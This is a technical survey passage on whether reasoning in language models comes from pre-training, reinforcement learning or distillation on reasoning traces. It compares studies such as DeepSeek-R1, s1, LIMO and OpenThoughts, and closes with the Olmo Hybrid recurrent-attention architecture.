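The trace helped because pre-training had taught the model the individual links but had given it no practice at predicting across more than one at a time. This benefit is different from the extra serial computation emphasised in the architectural view. A ten-layer network can follow two links in one pass, and when two variables did appear together in training, the model predicted one from the other almost perfectly without any steps.

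Every training sample in the experiment named its target at the top and then listed other variables before reaching it, so a model that imitated the data would write intermediate values first. In real text, authors often leave out these steps. The experiment therefore shows how next-token prediction can teach a model steps that it can combine, but it is weaker evidence that a model trained on ordinary text will write them out.

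### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In its report on R1, DeepSeek attributes reflection, the habit of going back over earlier steps, to the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) looked for reflection during pre-training, testing 40 checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) from OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights.

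For most of the tests, the researchers took a correct worked solution and had a stronger model introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer. They added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. A 7-billion-weight checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected the count. In a harder set of tests, each checkpoint had to continue from its own wrong solution.

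Testing 40 checkpoints on six sets of problems gave 240 combinations. Checkpoints recovered from other models' errors in 231 of them, and from their own in 154. These totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a combination counts if the checkpoint succeeded even once, and one set has more than 8,000 altered problems. Essential AI also counts every correct answer after a flawed solution as reflection, even if the answer never mentions the flaw, so a checkpoint could pass by ignoring the flawed solution and starting again.

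The trend over training is better evidence. When the errors came from elsewhere, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pre-training compute averaged 0.76 across the six sets, and most of the gains came from answers that explicitly pointed out the mistake. When the errors were the checkpoint's own, the correlation with compute on GSM8K was 0.75 for how often checkpoints pointed out a problem, but only 0.26 for how often they reached the right answer. Checkpoints seem to have improved more steadily at noticing errors than at fixing them, although this test was hard by design, since it used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed.

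The word "Wait," helped, but the checkpoints could sometimes recover without it. A base model rarely writes anything like it. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, reflected unprompted in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500. When given the start of a reasoning model's trace, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the reasoning model did so in nearly all. The 18.6% partly measures imitation, because the borrowed text is in a reasoning model's style and stops where "wait" came next.

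Even a 0.6% rate of reflection may be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 answers per question. If each had a 0.6% chance of containing reflection, about one group in eleven would include at least one such answer, which training could then reinforce. Reflection could therefore have begun before reinforcement learning, as Essential AI holds, and become common during it, as DeepSeek holds.

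### Drawing out reasoning without training

If a base model already contains good solutions, a better way of choosing among its outputs should find them. The usual way to get a model's single best response is to take the most probable token at every step. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) changed only the first step. They started a separate answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one in the usual way.

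One of Wang and Zhou's questions says that the speaker has three apples and their father has two more than that, and asks for the total. The most probable opening led straight to the wrong answer, 5, but some less probable openings led the model to work out that the father has five apples and the total is eight. When the model wrote out the steps, the gap in probability between its final answer and the next most probable one also tended to be wider. Wang and Zhou used this gap to choose among the answers from ten different openings, which raised the GSM8K score of the base version of PaLM 2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2% without any examples or instructions to reason.

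Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, favour whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a complete answer $x$, they sample from

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$. This is different from making each token choice more cautious. Suppose a model starts with a guess 60% of the time and with a useful step 40% of the time. The guess leads to ten equally likely continuations, each with an overall probability of 0.06, while the useful step leads to one continuation with a probability of 0.4. Raising only the first token's probabilities to the fourth power would make the model guess 84% of the time. Doing the same with complete answers makes it take the useful step more than 99% of the time, because $0.4^4$ is far larger than ten times $0.06^4$.

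There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. They repeatedly pick a point in the answer, have the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to the two versions' probabilities. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. The method uses no answer key, so the base model's probabilities were enough to pick out most of the solutions that GRPO would have made common.

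The method generates several times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and it starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. The result is good evidence that the model could solve these problems before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that training on general web text alone would have been enough.

### Different base models under the same training

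If pre-training supplies the ability, the same reinforcement learning should produce different results from different base models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, both transformers with about 3 billion weights. The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

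Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%. From around step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it began to check its results and abandon failing approaches. Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful answers, so Llama had too few examples to learn from.

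To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers "primed" Llama before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it briefly on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. After priming on traces with backtracking, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30–35%, so longer output alone didn't help. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they contained the right behaviours.

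The wrong solutions taught Llama to check and backtrack, but they can't have taught it which answers were right. The rewards then favoured the attempts in which checking and backtracking led to a correct result. This fits the view that the base model supplies the ability, if Llama could already do the arithmetic and lacked only this habit. It also supports the view that models learn to reason in post-training, because fine-tuning on traces supplied the habit.

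Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach Llama the habit through next-token prediction on more varied text. They searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They selected documents that contained these behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pre-training on the result. After reinforcement learning, this Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on similarly rewritten documents with little sign of the behaviours, improved only slightly, so Llama's gain probably didn't come from the format or the additional mathematics alone.

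Each set contained only 8.3 million tokens, about two millionths of the 4 trillion used to pre-train the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. Llama therefore needed little extra data to gain what it lacked, at least for one number game. *OctoThinker* (2025) covered mathematics more broadly and used far more data. It found that Llama models tended to give a final answer too early and repeat themselves during reinforcement learning, while Qwen models responded well.

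Researchers mid-trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of high-quality text, then split it into three branches, which trained on short reasoning traces, long ones or a mixture. This mid-training made Llama a suitable base for reinforcement learning. In related experiments with up to 100 billion tokens, more mid-training led to better results after reinforcement learning. Such work makes the views harder to separate, because a branch mid-trained on long reasoning traces learns from much the same material as a distilled model.

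### Separating size from data

"Scale" can mean more weights, more text or more computation. Researchers usually estimate training compute as $6nt$, where $n$ is the number of weights and $t$ the number of tokens, so a large model trained on fewer tokens can use the same compute as a small model trained on more. The OLMo 2 correlations combine model size and training length. When Essential AI compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones recovered from planted errors more often, which suggests that size matters within a model family.

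Between model families, training data can matter more than size. Gandhi and colleagues studied four behaviours: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Llama-3.1-70B generally showed them more often than Llama-3.2-3B, but Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four more often than either, with less than a twentieth of the larger Llama's weights. The threshold of around 100 billion weights that Wei and colleagues saw in 2022 applied only to the models of that time, since by 2025 a 3-billion-weight model could learn to benefit from long traces.

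Small models can have trouble learning from reasoning data that helps larger ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned models of several sizes on either long or short traces. The larger models generally gained more from the long traces, but those with up to about 3 billion weights often did better with short ones or a mixture. Larger models also need smaller weight updates to become reasoning models. Small models can easily pick up the style of reasoning. The 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model in Zhu and colleagues' test, for example, reflected in nearly every case. Their difficulty seems to be carrying out a long series of steps accurately, which fits the way errors compound from one step to the next.

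Better algorithms, as well as more compute, can improve a base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, but still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

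The effects of algorithms and scale are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability, and includes better filtering of training data. By that definition, choosing documents that contain more backtracking would be an algorithmic gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson imagines a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 at $10^{25}$. The larger improvement depends on both the algorithm and the added compute, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

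### Does better prediction mean better reasoning?

Pachocki proposes tracking progress by pre-training loss, also known as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines this as the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next token, so a lower loss is better. It works like the SFT loss, but OpenAI measures it on text held out from training.

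Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 base models on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. The typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token therefore grew by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. If loss translated directly into ability, abilities should have started to improve much faster in 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration.

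Abilities have also improved without a matching change in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Radar Digital also gives figures from Kaplan's post, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index results came from different test configurations, so small gaps may mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is harder to dismiss.

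These comparisons count against the idea that pre-training accounts for the differences between current models. They don't rule out Raschka's more modest position, that pre-training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. If so, o3 did better because its post-training made better use of a weaker base model, and the same post-training should have made GPT-4.5 reason better than o3. Comparing the two released models can't test this prediction, because they differ in both pre-training and post-training.

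## The view that training on traces teaches models to reason

Researchers can separate the effects of post-training from those of pre-training by training identical copies of one model differently. One copy might imitate traces from a stronger model, while another learns only from rewards for its own attempts. If the first copy then solves far more problems, the traces probably gave it something it could not easily find for itself. Such experiments provide the best evidence that post-training teaches models to reason.

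### Traces and rewards on the same base model

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RLVR on mathematics, code and science questions. The other, the distilled copy, had only SFT, on the same roughly 800,000 samples that turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into Dev3. The distilled copy outscored the RLVR copy by 72.6% to 47.0% on AIME 2024, by 57.2% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and by 62.1% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions).

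DeepSeek's early attempts at RLVR on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The answers grew longer, but the models tended to repeat themselves. A distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%. RLVR can still help at this size, since a 7-billion-weight mathematics model scored 22.3% with it, while the instruct version of the same model scored 7.9%.

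As with Dev3, the traces came from a model that had already been trained with RLVR, so these results don't show that SFT is the original source of the ability. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The size of the gap also varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) puts DeepSeek's average over four benchmarks at 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for RLVR alone, but the French company Mistral found a much smaller gap with a 24-billion-weight model, 60.71 against 58.91. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher. That model, DAPO-32B, which other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 93.6% on three tests, while a version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. Both models scored above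 90% on every test, which left little room for a difference.

### Why 920 traces can beat thousands of rewarded questions

Distillation can beat RLVR with far less data than DeepSeek used. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 write one solution to each. They kept every solution, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the set for five passes. They compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base model by RLVR alone.

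| Model | Training questions | AIME 2024 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | – | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| SimpleRL-32B (RLVR) | 8,000 | 27.3% | 5.4% |
| ORZ-32B (RLVR) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 20.9% |
| DAPO-32B (RLVR) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 13.8% |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 34.6% |

HMMT is another competition for high-school students, also with 30 problems. The scores are averages over 32 runs, so they vary less than scores from single runs.

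The result is less surprising when the training data is measured in tokens rather than questions. A reward gives the model at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, while a trace gives it a target for every token. The distilled model's AIME answers averaged about 14,000 tokens. If R1's 920 traces were of similar length, they contained about 13 million tokens of reasoning.

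The traces also gave the model examples of an approach it rarely used on its own. Hu and colleagues found that the base model and DAPO-32B both tended to set out a plan and follow it step by step, and that words like "wait" and "alternatively" were almost absent from DAPO-32B's answers. The distilled model often changed its approach and reassessed its progress. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to count these behaviours and found nearly eight of each per AIME answer. As with Gandhi and colleagues' Llama, these behaviours seem to have appeared too rarely in the base model's own answers for RLVR to reinforce them.

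Some of the gap may come from flaws in how the other groups set up RLVR. DAPO-32B's training questions all had whole-number answers, and it sometimes worked out a correct fraction and then gave a whole number instead. It scored 68.0% on MATH500, slightly below the base model. This flaw can't explain its lower score on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. ORZ-32B sometimes broke off mid-sentence and guessed when its trace neared the maximum length used in training.

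### Seventeen thousand traces and a small update

The most detailed study of what models learn from traces is *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answers without a long trace, on 17,000 mathematics and code traces from R1. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 problems to 17. Its score also rose from 47.6% to 60.3% on OlympiadBench and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench.

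Training on mathematics alone would not have had this effect. When the team trained the model on short worked solutions instead of long traces, its AIME score fell to 13.3% and its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, raised its AIME score to 40.0%. The model then wrote about 16,000 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825, and wrote more for harder problems than for easy ones.

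LoRA worked as well as training all the weights, although it updated fewer than 5% as many parameters. With 7,000 QwQ traces, full training averaged 62.7% over five benchmarks and rank-64 LoRA averaged 63.6%. With 17,000 traces, full training averaged 61.1% and LoRA averaged 64.4%. Earlier research had suggested that LoRA does poorly when a task requires a lot of new knowledge, so Li and colleagues infer that the model was mainly learning patterns of reasoning. Other researchers have since used much smaller updates.

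When they repeated the training on eight student models, seven improved noticeably, though by very different amounts. The team also gave the untrained students many attempts at each OlympiadBench problem and counted it as solved if any attempt matched the answer key. The untrained students needed between 2 and 16 attempts to match a single attempt after training. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the traces. This suggests that 17,000 traces mostly made students reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. However, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 stayed clearly above its base model's pass@k curve, so a larger set of traces may do more than improve reliability.

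### What happens when the traces are damaged

Li and colleagues tested which features of a trace the student learns from by altering the traces in various ways and training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They started with 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ. For one version, they instead used a similar number of traces with wrong answers. For others, they had another model divide each trace wherever it changed direction or began a check, then shuffled or deleted the pieces. They left the tidy solution that follows each trace intact.

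| Traces used for training | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |

(The figure for the untrained model appears to be a slip. The four scores published beside it average 54.2%.)

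The paper's results support a narrower claim than its subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" A student model can learn from traces full of arithmetic errors, but it learns little from traces whose steps don't follow from one another. Shuffling the steps removes content as well as structure, because their order is part of what the trace means. A shuffled proof contains the same sentences as the original but no longer proves anything.

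The experiment also cannot show that errors do no harm. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another small benchmark with 40 problems, make up half of each average. Most of the 3.2-point gap between correct and wrong answers comes from three AIME problems. Li and colleagues also removed sentences with words such as "wait", and removing 20% of them gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing half (65.9%). It is hard to see why removing fewer would do more harm, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance. The 10-point loss from shuffling is more reliable, because scores fell by 7 points on MATH500 and 9 on OlympiadBench, which have far more problems.

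One possible explanation for the collapse from 62.0% to 2.7% is how often the right digit still appears. If 70% of digits are replaced by random ones, the original digit appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies would still rank the right digit first. When every digit is random, the right one appears no more often than any other, and the student learns that numbers are unrelated to the calculation around them.

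Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do the arithmetic, which may be why it could learn despite so many errors in its training data. A weaker student might need the correct numbers, but Li and colleagues tried the damaged traces on only this model. In other experiments with capable students, correct answers also mattered less than one might expect. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama learned as much from wrong Countdown solutions as from correct ones, and the *OpenThoughts* project tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and found that none helped significantly.

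### Whether students copy only the style

A sceptic could accept all of these gains and still doubt that the student has learned to reason. R1's traces have a recognisable style, with frequent hesitations and second thoughts, and perhaps the student is only copying that style. Li and colleagues' damaged traces are a good test of this, because some of them taught the style without the reasoning.

When the researchers deleted 67% of the steps, the student still learned to write long, hesitant answers. Its answers on AIME averaged 6,798 tokens and 90 words or phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the untrained model hardly ever used. But its average accuracy over the four benchmarks was 53.5%, no better than before training. Students trained on traces with all the steps shuffled wrote answers of about 18,000 tokens, longer than those of students trained on correct traces. More than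 92% of the answers from students trained on shuffled steps opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was any reasoning to reconsider.

A student can also reach much of the accuracy without these words. When Li and colleagues removed every sentence containing them from the training traces, the student still averaged 63.0%. After training their distilled model, Hu and colleagues prevented it from writing "wait", "maybe", "but" and other typical words. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with DAPO-32B's and far above the base model's 16.8%. The model sometimes switched to Chinese to write that an approach might be wrong. The words help, then, but a student can use them and still not be accurate.

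This answers the objection about style, but it does not show whether the student learned new reasoning procedures or learned when to use ones it already had. Experiments that steer a base model's internal activations address that question more directly.

### A thousand traces or a million

Two well-known studies seem to show that training on more traces hardly helps, although it should if traces teach a model something substantial. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Li and colleagues measured the same model at 16.7% before this training, so the testing method alone can shift a score by three problems. The *s1* team's grader judged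 the answers correct in only 53.6% of the chosen traces.

Training on all 59,000 traces took more than 50 times the computation and gave 53.3%, a gain of one problem. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the larger set could be much better or somewhat worse. The choice of traces had a clearer effect. The model scored only 26.7% when trained on a thousand examples chosen only for variety, and the interval for that shortfall, −40 to −10 points, excludes zero.

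In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples picked from tens of millions of candidate problems, and it scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The same model scored 50.2% when trained instead on 114,000 traces from an early *OpenThoughts* dataset. In separate tests with 500 training problems each, models trained on harder problems scored about 16 points higher on AIME than those trained on easy ones, and models trained on the best-organised solutions scored about 15 points higher than those trained on the sketchiest.

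Both teams believe the ability was already in the model and that fine-tuning activated it. The best evidence is a comparison in *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of weights, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, 47 points lower than the newer model. The newer model had better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code, but Alibaba had also changed its post-training. Hu and colleagues started from the base model instead because, they say, Qwen2.5's instruct models have typically already been through reinforcement learning.

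The evidence for large datasets comes mainly from smaller student models. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of traces, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million traces. The trained model scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. At every size they tried, their data gave better results than other public sets, and accuracy was still rising at the largest sizes. Their comparison, which used the same student model, included the small sets from *LIMO* and a revised version of *s1*.

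Over four generations of the project, the AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% with 17,000 traces to 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The questions and the teacher also changed, so the added data can't account for all of the gain. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found the same trend in tasks that require a model to use software tools. An 8-billion-weight model solved 26.3% of a set of real programming issues after training on 31,600 examples and 39.7% after 100,000.

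Both sets of findings can hold if the amount of data a student needs depends on how much it can already do. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct occasionally solves many hard problems, so a thousand good traces may be enough to teach it to work at greater length and check its answers. A weaker student also has to learn to carry out the steps. Llama-3.1-8B gained little from Li and colleagues' 17,000 traces, but a Llama model of the same size reached 50.4% on AIME after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. Even strong students seem to benefit from more data. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6%, well above the results of *s1* and *LIMO*, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

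### Passes, learning rate and length

Comparisons between small and large datasets are easy to misread, because a larger dataset also gives the model more updates per pass. With Li and colleagues' batches of 96 traces, one pass over 17,000 traces makes about 177 updates, while one pass over 1,000 makes about 10. If the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is low and the model sees a small set only once, training may end before the model has learned what the set contains. LoRA also needs its own learning rate. Li and colleagues found that it performs as well as full training, but they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA.

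Training several times on a small set of traces can work better than training once on a large set. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this across several models and data sources for a fixed number of updates, though the reason remains unclear. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that eight passes over 2,500 traces beat one pass over 20,000 by a wide margin, with 640 updates in each case. Eight passes over all 20,000 did better still, but that run used batches eight times as large to keep the number of updates equal. The model therefore processed eight times as much text, so the advantage may not come only from the greater variety of traces.

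The length of the traces matters too. In *Z1* (2025), a model trained on the longest available traces wrote more and scored higher than one trained on a random selection. But length is only a rough guide to quality. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the 1,000 longest traces in their collection worked less well overall than training on 1,000 selected for difficulty and variety as well.

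### The match between teacher and student

Models that reason better don't always produce better training traces. Guha and colleagues found that traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B taught their Qwen student better than traces from R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. One possible reason is that QwQ-32B and the student belong to the same family of models. SFT has the largest effect on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so when a trace is in an unfamiliar style, much of the training may go into matching its wording.

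In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tested this idea by keeping a teacher's answers and replacing its traces. Wang trained a Qwen model to take a question and its final answer and reconstruct the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the same family. The trained model then wrote new traces for 5,000 coding examples with answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

| Traces | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
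|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems. The student trained on the rewritten traces had better final scores on both, and on MBPP+ it was ahead at all five points where Wang measured. But its 3.7-point lead on HumanEval+ is only six problems, and Wang trained one student per dataset. The HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable 5's own traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training and then recovered to 64.6%, so the final ranking could depend on when training stopped.

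Qwen3.8-Max's own traces and answers did much worse than Fable 5's, so a familiar style was not enough. The rewritten traces may also differ from real ones in ways other than style. The model that wrote them already had the answer, so they may wander less. Wang, who promotes a service that sells such traces, acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate style from other differences.

Li and colleagues' results also show that a teacher's ability can matter more than whether it belongs to the same model family as the student. Their Qwen student scored 56.7% on AIME after training on 17,000 traces from R1, but only 33.3% after training on 17,000 from QwQ-32B-Preview, which is also a Qwen model but is earlier and weaker than the QwQ-32B used in *OpenThoughts*. QwQ-32B-Preview itself scored 33.3% in their tests.

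### How later training can remove the traces

A model can stop writing traces as easily as it learns to write them. Companies often adapt a reasoning model to their own field by fine-tuning it on questions and answers without traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) did this to four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using LoRA and a set of chemistry questions. They then measured how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace before its answer.

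For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with such a trace fell to zero, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have seemed successful. A version of Llama distilled from R1 also stopped writing traces when the training examples left out the reasoning section, but it still wrote them for 71% of the questions when the examples included an empty one.

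The habit of writing traces also weakened in subjects outside the new training. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a proper trace for only 60% of the problems. It got 98% of those right but only 80% overall, so it must have solved about 53% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the model skipped the trace on harder problems, but fine-tuning seems mostly to have suppressed the trace and left the ability to use one largely intact.

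Twist and colleagues prevented much of the decline without new traces. They gave each training example an empty reasoning section and excluded that section from the training loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for writing nothing there. This kept traces common on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and to a lesser extent on the chemistry questions. Adding traces from GPT-5 mini to the training examples also worked well for most models, but it made Olmo-3-7B worse. That model often left its traces unfinished, and after training on the added traces it completed them for only 22% of GSM8K problems.

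## What changes when the architecture differs and the training stays the same

In the experiments in the last section, researchers trained copies of one network in different ways. Measuring what architecture contributes requires giving two different networks the same training. Such pairs are rare at useful sizes because they require paying for two full training runs.

The closest comparison so far is between two models with about 7 billion weights each. One is Olmo 3, the transformer whose Instruct version could not follow even four swaps without a trace. The other is a hybrid that mixes attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) kept every fourth layer of Olmo 3 as ordinary attention, replaced the other 75% with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet, and otherwise stayed close to the original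 recipe.

### How Gated DeltaNet stores and updates information

A Gated DeltaNet layer has several heads that work side by side, and each keeps its memory in a matrix $S$. From the current token, a head computes a key $k_t$ (a vector of length 1), a value $v_t$, a query $q_t$ and two numbers between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. It then updates the matrix and reads from it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

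The last term of the update stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. If the memory was empty, a query equal to $k_t$ then returns exactly $v_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$ makes older contents fade, and the bracket changes what the head had already stored under that key.

The bracket is what allows the layer to track state. In the five-cup problem, suppose that each of the first five columns of $S$ describes the cup in one position. To swap positions 1 and 2, the head can use a key with $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the first place, $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the second and zeros elsewhere. It stores nothing new and sets $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ close to 1. For the first two columns, the bracket is then approximately

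$$I - 2k_t k_t^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges them. Without the factor of 2, all four entries would be 1/2. Both columns would turn into the average of the two, and the model could no longer tell which cup was where.

One layer makes an update like this for every token, so it can process a thousand swaps as a thousand updates in order, without writing out any steps. That takes the network beyond TC0, if TC0 and NC1 differ. Training stays practical because each update is a matrix operation, and hardware can merge such operations in pairs. Mamba, another common recurrent design, scales each part of its memory separately and can't exchange two parts, so it stays within TC0 like a transformer.

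Attention is better at recall than recurrence. Keys in Olmo Hybrid's recurrent heads have 96 components, so at most 96 keys can be perpendicular to one another, and any further key must overlap with earlier ones. If two keys overlap by 0.3, a query for the first value returns that value plus about 0.3 times the second. An attention layer avoids this by keeping a separate key and value for every token, but it takes far more memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues put a full attention layer at 512 megabytes and a Gated DeltaNet layer at about one megabyte.

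A hybrid can combine the two abilities. For example, a program might have five variables that each hold a position in a long list of bits, swap their values many times, and then look up the bit at the position in the first variable. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this for any number of swaps and any length of list, because the recurrent layers can track the swaps and an attention layer can do the lookup. A purely recurrent network can't, and neither can a transformer if TC0 and NC1 differ. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports a similar division in hybrid language models, where the recurrent layers help build the query and attention retrieves the answer.

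In small networks trained on this task, the hybrid stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network both got worse as the problems grew. A hybrid without the factor of 2 fell to 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. So the theory predicts well what small networks learn when their training data consists of the task itself.

### Better pre-training, for uncertain reasons

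During pre-training on up to 6 trillion tokens, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, with 49% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens.

Architecture may not account for all of this, because the team also gave Olmo Hybrid an improved data mix from the larger Olmo 3 32B and a different learning-rate schedule. An early run with the original mix showed similar trends, but better evidence comes from smaller models that differed only in architecture and had 60 million to 1 billion weights. The hybrids learned more from each token, and the fitted curves project that a 7-billion-weight transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss.

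Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid learns faster because it can express more. In their account, text contains many small tasks, and a network learns them one after another. If the architecture can express a task, a small part of the network can learn the general rule. If not, the network has to memorise common cases, which takes more examples.

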